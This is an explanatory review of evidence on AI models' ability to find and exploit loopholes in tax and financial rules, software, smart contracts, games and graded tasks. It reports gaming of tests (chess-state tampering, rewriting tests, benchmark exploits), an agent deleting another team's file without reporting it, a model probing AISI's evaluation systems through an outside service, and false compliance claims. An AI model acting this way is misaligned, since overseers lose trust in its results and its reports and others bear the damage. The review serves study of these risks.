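A refusal is therefore a missing result in a test of ability, not a low score. In SocioHack, the difference in refusals may not come from the wording alone, because the open request also left out the points list and the rules in force, but this doesn't make a refusal a sign of inability.

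Refusal is also a weak safeguard if a plan never mentions a loophole. As a second safeguard, Liu and colleagues had the model review its own plans and flag exploitative ones. It flagged 37% of the loopholes on average. It did fairly well when a plan used openly legal or ethical language, but poorly when the loophole lay in an unclear procedure or in how institutions interact.

This resembles agreement bias in the tax experiments, where models accepted strategies that a lawyer had sabotaged. But here the model had to judge whether a plan was exploitative, which is partly a moral question, and a model could understand exactly how a plan works without considering it wrong. The judge also sometimes mistook compliance for a loophole, so some of the unflagged plans may have been innocent, and the true share of exploitative plans that the model caught could be somewhat higher than 37%.

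### The evidence on financial rules

Research papers contain very little direct evidence on whether models can find gaps in financial regulation other than tax. Most of it comes from a few settings in SocioHack, including an American securities rule on insider trading, credit card reward schemes and bankruptcy. SocioHack also has a setting on international corporate tax avoidance.

The trained model found four of the ten insider trading loopholes, nine of the ten in bankruptcy and eight of the ten in corporate tax. It found eight of the ten credit card loopholes in the longer run of 100 rounds. These figures are unstable, so they don't show that securities rules are harder to exploit than bankruptcy law. When the researchers changed the training settings to try to suppress loophole-finding, the insider trading result ranged from three to six, and several of the intended defenses led to more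 finds than the original run.

Liu and colleagues cite two studies of pricing as earlier evidence that models can discover loopholes. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion, and the copies could communicate only through their prices. They still reached prices well above the competitive level. With one wording of the instructions, the firms' total profit came close to a monopolist's. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the result also holds for GPT-5.2.

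Competition law mainly targets agreements between firms. These agents made none, but customers still paid more, so this is a gap of a kind. However, the agents never read competition law or looked for what it allows. Fish and colleagues found that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. When the researchers returned to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set higher prices. The study shows that models can end up in a gap while pursuing profit, but it doesn't show that they can find one in a set of rules.

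The effect also depends on the market. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran similar experiments with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model. Two agents told to pursue long-run profit set prices 22% above the competitive level. The gap fell to 10% when one agent pursued only short-run profit, and to 7% when one had less information about its rival's past prices. With five agents pursuing long-run profit, it was 3%. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely changed the gap, which was 21%. Both studies concern the prices of ordinary products, so they provide little evidence about banking or securities rules.

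Studies that use financial rules mostly test whether models obey them or notice violations. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) simulates a trading agent that can move a share price by writing social media posts. Talking up a share with false claims to sell it is securities fraud in the United States, so an agent that did this would break a rule rather than exploit a gap in one. *FinGuard* (2026) draws on 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents to train and test models that detect non-compliant questions and answers. Recognizing that an answer breaks a rule is useful for checking a plan, but it doesn't require noticing what the rule fails to cover.

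*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models for compliance in a simulated stock market. Software blocks any order that breaks the market's rules or exceeds what the trader can afford. It rejected 8.9% of the orders from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% of those from Claude Fable and 18.9% of those from Kimi K3. Astra's low figure partly reflects caution, because it submitted no orders in about 42% of its sessions, and those sessions count as having no rejections.

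An older DeepSeek model, acting as a trader, wrote that a share had risen 15.4%, beyond the 10% daily limit. It then tried to sell at that price and wrote that the order complied with every rule. A model that makes this mistake would also be unreliable at checking whether a proposed exploit stays within the rules.

Luo and colleagues also asked models to audit orders that another model had submitted. Claude Fable became more likely to approve a forbidden order when it could read the other model's reasons. A lawyer's analysis also seemed to sway Claude Sonnet 4 in the tax experiments, but that analysis may often have been right. In the audits, the software had already established that the orders broke the rules, so the additional approvals were errors. Explicitly telling Claude Fable to check the order against the rules reduced these errors.

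## Software flaws and smart contracts

Software is the best-measured kind of rule system because evaluators can usually run a proposed exploit to see whether it works. Nobody could try the SocioHack plans on a real agency or company, so a language model had to estimate their effects.

Suppose the town library replaces its lending desk with a program that records loans and charges fines. An evaluator can copy the program onto a spare computer, enter a year of Ben's returns and new loans in a few seconds, and check how much he owes. If he owes nothing, the trick works, because no librarian can refuse him. The evaluator doesn't have to guess what a court would decide.

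Running an exploit does not establish that the library's developers meant to prevent it. For most software this hardly matters, since everyone agrees, for example, that a web page should not be able to take over the computer that displays it. A successful run also does not show how many other flaws the model missed, so evaluators need a list of known flaws to measure recall, as they do in law.

### Finding, reproducing and exploiting a flaw

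A model *finds* a flaw when it notices a weakness without being told about it. It *reproduces* a known flaw when it writes an input that triggers the flaw, usually crashing the program. It *exploits* a flaw when it goes beyond the crash and achieves something an attacker wants, such as running their own code on someone else's machine. These skills correspond roughly to spotting, checking and carrying out an exploit in law.

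CyberGym measures how well models can reproduce 1,507 past flaws in real programs. In the usual form of the test, the model reads a description of a flaw and writes an input to trigger it. The attempt counts only if the input crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one, which shows that the model triggered the right flaw.

When *CyberGym* (Wang et al., 2026) introduced the test, the best systems succeeded about 20% of the time. According to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies have now reported more than 90%.

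The test has little room left to distinguish between strong models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. The instructions also don't make it very clear that only the described flaw counts. When any crash counts, the leading models succeed on more than 95% of tasks, so in some of the recorded failures the model may have triggered a different, real flaw. Wang et al. found 34 previously unknown flaws during their work, which suggests this is plausible.

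Two newer tests of exploitation are harder. One, *ExploitGym* (2026), contains 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript). The model is given an input that triggers a flaw. It must then manage to run unauthorized code and prove it by retrieving a secret string. A language model judges whether it used the intended flaw, so even this test relies partly on a model's opinion.

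ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in V8 with the browser's usual defenses switched on. It divides an attack into 16 steps, from partial progress to full control, and a program rather than a human or model judge checks each one. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the checks use randomized conditions, so a model can't pass by copying a fixed answer. Partial credit helps avoid the floor effect that made results on the planted legal puzzles hard to interpret.

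Finding flaws is the hardest of the three to measure. Epoch AI knew of no public test of finding flaws in source code where leading models still had much room to improve. The closest substitute was a private Anthropic test in which models must find and trigger flaws. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tests discovery, reproduction and repair in one chain.

The table compares the April 2026 version of Claude Mythos Preview with other Claude models, using figures from Cheng and colleagues, depthfirst and Epoch AI.

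| Skill | Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and triggering | Anthropic's private test | 76.7% | 61.5% (Opus 4.8) |
| Reproducing | CyberGym | 83.1% | 74% (Opus 4.6) |
| Exploiting, most defenses off | ExploitGym | 157 of 898 | 15 of 898 (Opus 4.6) |
| Exploiting, defenses on | ExploitBench, full control | 21 of 41 | 0 of 41 (Opus 4.6) |

The differences are modest in the first two rows and very large in the last two. This is partly because the comparison models differ, with Opus 4.8 being newer than Opus 4.6, and partly because of the ceiling on CyberGym scores. Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, scored 80% on the private flaw-finding test.

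Mythos Preview did better on ExploitGym than its raw score suggests, because only 60–70% of the flaws, by its creators' estimate, allow an attacker to run code at all. If the true figure is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the flaws that allow this, with a limit of two hours per flaw. It captured the secret string in 226 tasks, including those where it attacked through a flaw other than the intended one.

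### The Claude Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It said the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's summary of the announcement in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in free usage, so that they could secure their own software.

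Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic write that they were more worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into working components of an attack, and combine these into a complete attack, than about its ability to find flaws.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It did not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary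 computer systems rather than the equipment.

A month later, AISI published better results. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Shah writes that the model appears to have gained new capabilities, but Epoch AI attributes the "Cooling Tower" result to the version that Glasswing participants had received on 7 April, and notes that some early evaluations used a weaker checkpoint (a saved copy from earlier in training). AISI's first figures therefore seem to describe a weaker model than the one companies were already using. Outside evaluators need to know which version they are testing, because even a careful test of a weaker version can understate the risk.

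AISI's simulations also had no defenders watching the network, and Mythos Preview was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system. But the model was still making progress when it reached the computing limit, so its scores probably understate what it can do in these simulations.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests, most of them about exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Together with the ExploitBench results, this is good evidence of a jump in models' ability to exploit software flaws.

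The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. In April, the number of serious recorded flaws at 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. The rise could come from a better model or from spending far more on the search, since a company that used last year's model to read four times as much code would also find more flaws. Several partners praised the model highly, but they had received it for free.

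Mythos Preview reported five problems in curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data. One was a real flaw of low severity, and the other four were false positives. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model did better than the AI tools the project had used before. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. That may be right, but even an excellent model would get this result if the code had almost no flaws left. A fair comparison would give old and new models the same budget and the same unexamined code.

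The security startup AISLE gave a different reply to Anthropic, reporting that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If so, the knowledge needed to understand these flaws was already widely available. But recognizing a flaw in code that someone has picked out is easier than finding it among millions of lines. A small model that also reported flaws in thousands of sound passages would be of little use to attackers or defenders. AISLE's result gives good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was the first model able to recognize these flaws, but it does little to weaken the evidence on exploitation.

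Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. This would fit its skill at exploitation, because a model that can build a working exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real, a check that the models in the tax experiments didn't have.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Anthropic controlled the risk from Mythos Preview by restricting who could use it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes its models' weights, the files that let anyone run and modify a model, so it can't restrict access afterwards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI puts open models four to seven months behind closed ones in this area and warns that they create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

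In October 2026 Moonshot tried to reduce a new model's hacking ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed this ability kept rising as training continued. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from its results. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

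Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test. The model gets the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and three attempts to exploit it with the defenses on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
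| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal erased 9.5 points of a 57-point gain. This somewhat understates its effect, because allowing three attempts per task brings strong models' scores close to the maximum. If the attempts were independent, the two versions of K3.1 Pro would succeed on about 54% and 43% of single attempts, and K3 on about 13%. By that measure, the removal erased a little over a quarter of the gain. This correction is rough because attempts at the same task are not independent.

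Either way, most of the improvement remained. General coding skill most likely accounts for much of it. Exploiting a flaw mostly requires the ability to trace data through a large program, form a theory about why it crashes and keep testing until the theory works. Maier goes further and writes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, but this is hard to reconcile with the security tasks in its reinforcement learning.

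Some of the remaining ability may also come from security material that Moonshot's filter missed or that Kimi K3 was trained on earlier. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, so removing data from the later stages would not erase abilities K3 already had.

The experiment suggests that this skill is partly separable from general ability, but not enough to make a strong coding model harmless by filtering its data. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, so it was still a strong programmer after the filtering. Running the unfiltered version on the same test would show whether the filtering reduced ordinary coding skill. It would also be useful to know how much it would cost to restore the lost ability by training the published weights on security material.

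Without the cut, Moonshot's model would have beaten DeepSeek's, the best open model on this test. Preventing that is a modest achievement, but it is close to Moonshot's stated goal of not advancing what freely available models can do. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot made the decision amid growing fears that more autonomous AI could accelerate hacking.

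Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment in law. A developer could remove descriptions of tax shelters from a model's training data and test whether the model still devised such shelters. If law resembles software, general legal skill would make up for much of the missing data.

### Smart contracts as financial rules

A *smart contract* is a program that holds money and pays it out according to its code. It runs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. People use smart contracts to trade, lend and borrow. The code that administers a loan also sets its rules, so an evaluator can test a set of financial rules by running the code.

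A smart contract pays whoever satisfies its code. If the code is flawed, the loss is often immediate and irreversible, and there is usually no court or agency to limit the damage. Exploiting the flaw to take the money may still be a crime, even though the code allows it.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, built SCONE-bench from 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The model being tested receives a contract's code and a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment. It has an hour to find the flaw and write a program that takes the money. The evaluators run this program and check whether the model gains at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency.

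This minimum is meant to stop a model from passing by making a tiny profit from price differences between exchanges, which does not exploit any gap. The minimum is practical, but the need for it shows that profit alone does not prove that someone defeated the purpose of the rules. SCONE-bench mostly avoids this problem by using contracts that people had already attacked.

Ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, or 51%, and took a simulated $550.1 million.

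### Scoring in money

Xiao and colleagues prefer to report results in dollars because attackers care about how much they can take. A success rate treats two attacks on the same contract as equal even if one takes far more. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by attacking every place where the same flaw put money at risk. Policymakers may also find a dollar loss easier to understand than a percentage of solved tasks.

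But the total depends heavily on a few contracts with large balances. Among the newer contracts that models exploited, two accounted for 92% of the value. Xiao and colleagues also found no meaningful correlation between an exploit's complexity and its revenue, which depended mainly on how much money the contract held. A model could therefore exploit many difficult contracts and earn less than one that exploited a single easy contract with a large balance.

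Dollars are a reasonable measure of potential harm but a poor measure of skill. Xiao and colleagues report that revenue from exploiting the newer contracts doubled about every 1.3 months over a year. Because two contracts account for so much of the value, the share of contracts exploited is a safer measure of progress. That share also rose quickly, from 2% to 56% of the newer contracts over the same period.

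Tax researchers could also score strategies by how much money each one saves, but they would have to multiply that amount by the chance that the strategy survives an audit and a trial. Nobody can determine that chance by running the strategy.

### Contracts attacked after the training cutoff

Blockchain attacks attract detailed public write-ups, so *contamination*, the presence of test answers in a model's training data, is a serious concern. To address this, Xiao and colleagues separately scored the contracts that attackers exploited after each model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends.

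Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these 34 newer contracts, worth up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of the 20 that came after its cutoff. The success rate was no lower than on the full set, so memory probably explains little of the models' performance. With only 34 contracts, though, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points.

*CyberChainBench* (2026), which covers 541 real incidents, warns that even when an attack is too recent for a model to have seen, the model may have read about similar ones. This is less troubling than direct memorization, because human auditors also learn from past attacks. But it means that a good score shows skill at recognizing familiar kinds of flaw in new code, and may not show skill at finding new kinds.

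Xiao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, so the average profit per exploit was only $109. Four days after the models found the flaws, an attacker independently used one of them to take about $1,000.

The checking methods available in tax law would have been impractical for this search, because fewer than one contract in a thousand yielded an exploit. If a model had judged the contracts by reading them and wrongly flagged a third of the sound ones, the rate at which o3 wrongly accepted sabotaged tax strategies, experts would have had to examine about 950 false alarms to find two flaws. Instead, a computer rejected the failed exploits, at an average cost of $1.22 per contract.

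Cheng and colleagues later repeated the benchmark with 12 contracts that attackers had exploited after 1 January 2026, by which time all the tested models' training data had ended. Given eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million, and most of the difference came from contracts that only Mythos Preview could exploit. Because the sample is small, a model that succeeds on 78% of such contracts would still get a perfect score about 5% of the time.

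### EVMbench and the dispute over the bottleneck

OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released a second test, EVMbench, in February 2026. It uses 117 serious flaws from 40 security audits and has three kinds of task (OpenAI, *Introducing EVMbench*, 2026). In *detect* mode, the model audits a smart contract's code and reports flaws. In *patch* mode, it repairs the code without breaking it. In *exploit* mode, it attacks a copy of the contract and tries to take the money.

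GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% in exploit mode, up from 33.3% for GPT-5 about six months earlier. Models did worse at detection, where the best one found 45.6% of the flaws in the original version of the test. OpenAI observed that models sometimes stopped after finding one problem instead of auditing everything, which partly explains the lower score.

The two modes also use different kinds of evidence. In exploit mode, a program checks whether the money moved. In detect mode, a model judge compares the report with a list of flaws that human auditors found. If a model reports something not on the list, OpenAI has no reliable way to tell whether it is a new flaw or a false positive, a weakness shared by the searches for legal loopholes.

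The list of flaws may contain mistakes. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed part of the test and concluded that four of the listed flaws cannot be exploited. A model that correctly ignored them would lose points. All four come from code for one payment network, so they do not show how common such errors are elsewhere. OpenZeppelin was preparing its own AI security tools, but anyone with the code can check its claims by testing whether the attacks work.

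OpenZeppelin also complained of contamination, because most of the audits were public before the models' training ended. To address this, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) used 22 attacks that took place after every tested model was released. Release dates are a stricter standard than training cutoffs, which developers report and outsiders cannot easily check. The best model detected 65% of the flaws, but no model completed an exploit in any of 110 trials.

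Peng and colleagues conclude that exploiting a flaw is harder than finding one. EVMbench reasonably concluded the opposite, because a model's exploit score rose from 65.2% to 95.7% when it was given hints about the flaw. Both findings could be true of their own tests, because the 22 real attacks required a model to gather information from the blockchain, get the tokens it needed and end with a profit, all without hints.

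The zero is still surprising because models of about the same generation exploited more than half of the newer contracts in SCONE-bench. SCONE-bench gave models a starting balance of a million units of currency and a tool for finding trading routes, and it counted the best of eight attempts. These advantages may explain much of the difference, though the two tests also used different contracts. Peng and colleagues found smaller effects from the setup in their own tests. An open-source scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and take repeated steps, beat the developers' own scaffolds in five of six comparisons, by 1.7 to 5 points.

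Peng and colleagues ran all their trials before the release of Mythos Preview, which exploited every contract in the later SCONE-bench run. That run used a different setup, so it does not directly overturn their result. But it suggests that their zero successes in 110 trials reflect the limits of the models and tools of March 2026 rather than a lasting gap between models' ability to find flaws and their ability to exploit them.

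## Exploits in games and graded tasks

People who test models' software skills usually give a model some code and tell it to break in. Researchers who study games and automatically graded tasks more often give the model an ordinary goal, such as winning or passing a set of tests, and count how often it cheats. These counts measure how willing a model is to cheat and are weak evidence of how many gaps it could find if it tried.

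Suppose a library contest gives children a point for each book they return. Ben could win by repeatedly borrowing and returning the same picture book. If he asks a model for help and it tells him to read more, the model may have missed the exploit, or found it but not mentioned it.

### The boat race and hide-and-seek

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average.

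Three years later, OpenAI researchers rewarded one team of simulated agents for staying out of sight and another for spotting them. According to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), the agents got no reward for using objects, but the hiders learned to shelter behind them and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. Later the seekers learned to ride to a shelter on top of a box.

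Both are examples of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates agents that exploit a poor measure of the goal, as the boat did, from agents that exploit a weakness in the simulated world, as the seekers did. Both found their gaps through trial and error rather than by reading rules, and the seekers needed about 100 million rounds just to learn to use ramps.

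### Language models that cheat to win

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of small grid puzzles, including a boat race much like CoastRunners. The models saw the grid and the available moves but were not told the aim. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off one reward tile, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. This exploit doesn't show that GPT-5-mini was the more cunning model, because it earned less than racing honestly. GPT-5-mini averaged only 9.43 points of visible reward, against 24.07 for the Qwen model.

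The Qwen model also did well by accident on a puzzle that tests whether an agent resists being switched off. It walked onto the tile that shuts it down because it mistook the tile for an item to collect. A model can therefore behave well because it misunderstands the puzzle, just as it can cheat because it plays poorly.

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, put models in a losing chess position against Stockfish, a program that plays far better than any person. As *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) recounts, reasoning models often altered the state of the game rather than lose. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 88% of the basic trials and o1-preview in 36%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat only after a hint that normal play would not succeed. The hint did not tell them how to cheat, so the trials without it were a poor measure of whether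 they could think of a way.

### Tasks that no honest program can pass

In chess, someone must decide which moves count as cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem with programming tasks that a model cannot pass honestly. It takes existing tasks and changes the automatic tests to contradict the written instructions, so a correct program fails and any pass reveals an exploit. For example, the instructions might call for a function that doubles a number, while a test expects it to turn 2 into 5.

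The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and, if a test was wrong, to stop and explain why. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set based on real software projects, but on only 2.9% of those in a similar set of short programming puzzles.

The wording of the instructions mattered even more. On another set of puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when the prompt told it to implement the function and pass all the tests without modifying them. Under the strict instructions, it cheated 1% of the time, although its ability to cheat had not changed. Letting it hand a faulty task back to a person also reduced its cheating on one set of software projects, from 54% to 9%.

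Ability affects these rates somewhat. A model that tries to cheat but fails the tests counts as honest, so a low rate can come from restraint or incompetence. A high rate is more informative, because each pass proves that the model found at least one working exploit.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. Its reward-hacking test measures how often 20 models cheat while completing ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant.

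| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could come from a single scenario in which it cheated one time in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios. The difference between the two models' cheating rates is too large to be noise.

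The table is not a ranking of skill at finding gaps. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. That takes no ingenuity, and it looks more like a plain violation than the use of a loophole. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders cannot check how many require a clever exploit.

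AISI found cheating in its tests of hacking ability, where models must find a hidden string without leaving the area set for the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates across 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats its rates as lower bounds because the language model used to detect cheating may have missed some cases.

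AISI found that more capable models did not attempt to cheat more often, and concluded that training methods strongly shape the behavior. Zhong and colleagues had generally seen more cheating from more capable models, so the relationship probably varies with the test and the models tested. If capable models can have low cheating rates, a low rate does not show that a model is less capable.

A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. One incident cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests that some models will search much harder for an exploit when they cannot complete a task honestly.

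### Why a low rate can hide a high ability

Other studies support that suggestion. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check. Some models almost never cheated on the standard tasks but cheated more often on harder variants. Thaman's explanation is that training suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution.

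Teammates also affect whether an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Copying a visible cheat takes less skill than inventing one, so this figure alone is weak evidence of an ability to find exploits. But when the agents moved to a new problem and had no teammates' work to copy, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no previous work. Many agents that would otherwise have looked honest were evidently able to find a way to cheat.

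Prompts have a similar effect in security tasks. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges for the security company Dreadnode. Strict warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, although four models cheated more after a warning. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers toward probing the test's infrastructure, so some models may respond to a warning by looking for less obvious shortcuts.

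Cheating can distort measurements of other skills too. When given no warning, the models in this study passed 41.5% of the challenges but solved only 26.1% without cheating. An evaluator who looked only at the pass rate would have overestimated their hacking skill by more than half.

However, a model with little ability to find exploits can still have a high exploit rate. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which models could score well by unwanted means. In one, a sales agent can reach its quarterly quota only by recording an invalid sale. Grok 4 exploited the settings most often, and two Claude models did so least often. The researchers chose exploits that need little skill so that they could compare weak and strong models. This makes sense for measuring willingness, but a model could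 reach the maximum rate without being able to find subtle exploits. The researchers acknowledge that their settings may miss more complex exploits.

### Asking openly for the gap

A test of ability would limit the effect of the model's willingness as far as possible. The evaluator would tell the model to find every way to win the library's contest without reading, let it keep trying, and run each idea in a copy of the contest. The score would be the share of known gaps the model found, and refusals would count as missing results.

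*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) embeds known exploits in computer tasks so that software can detect when a model uses one. Efroni varied how much the prompt revealed about the exploit to test whether this would prevent cheating. An evaluator could use the same tasks to measure ability by asking models to find the exploits.

In games, the closest published tests measure how well models find bugs. *GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested models on 30 small games containing 124 bugs that professional testers had confirmed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding 48.39% of the bugs when it could take 500 steps and read the design documents and source code. With 50 steps and only a player's view, the same model found 16.94%.

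*Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) describes a newer test by two researchers at the game company Riot Games. They planted one defect in each of 48 quests in an unpublished role-playing game, which no model could have read about in training, and told the models to complete the quests and report any problems. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each found 31 of the 48 defects (64.6%). A model judge with access to the game's code confirmed 66 of Astra's 67 reports and marked the other as inconclusive. The confirmed reports included 11 defects that nobody had planted.

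This study measures both recall and precision, which the planted puzzles in law do not. Agents can also find bugs in games already on the market. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) reports that agents outperformed human testers on two commercial online games and found four previously unknown bugs.

However, most game bugs are not exploitable gaps. If a designer puts an essential object behind a wall, the quest is broken, but no player gains from it. Eleven of the 48 planted defects were problems like misleading directions or spoilers. A model that notices a broken quest may still overlook a working quest that players can repeat for endless rewards.

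There seems to be no published test in which models are openly asked for exploits in a game and their answers are scored against a list of known ones. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) came fairly close. Its prompts encouraged models to be creative, or even evil, at tic-tac-toe, and the models described several ways around the rules. When told not to lose, they often refused to play. The models could not carry out their ideas, so the study does not show which would have worked.

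The best evidence of ability comes from graded tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, a system that instructs a coding agent to get the highest possible score on a benchmark without solving any of its tasks. They ran it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on ten popular benchmarks. It produced working exploits for all ten and near-perfect scores on nine. It also reported 219 flaws, though some may not be exploitable on their own.

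Claude models cheated least in the eight settings tested by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, but Anthropic's agent could exploit every benchmark when openly told to. The comparison is not controlled, because the two studies used different tasks and probably different Claude models. Still, it gives good reason not to treat a low cheating rate as evidence that a model can't cheat.

BenchJack had help that an ordinary agent would lack, including a list of eight common kinds of flaw and tools for scanning code. Nobody knows how many flaws it missed. Wang and colleagues used it to audit benchmarks and did not compare models. They also had a second agent repair each flaw that BenchJack exploited. On four of the better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10%.

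### From games to law and finance

Nobody seems to have tested whether models that are good at exploiting games are also good at finding gaps in law or finance. The available studies mainly concern whether a model's willingness to use exploits carries over to other settings, and their results are mixed.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one coding problem to another. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried the habit over much more readily. If the habit does not always spread between coding problems, it may not spread from games to tax law either.

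Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found some carry-over to business settings. They compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on material that included mathematics and code. The rate of exploitation rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, such as the sales quota. Some of the increase could be because the later models were more capable, since the earlier ones often couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat.

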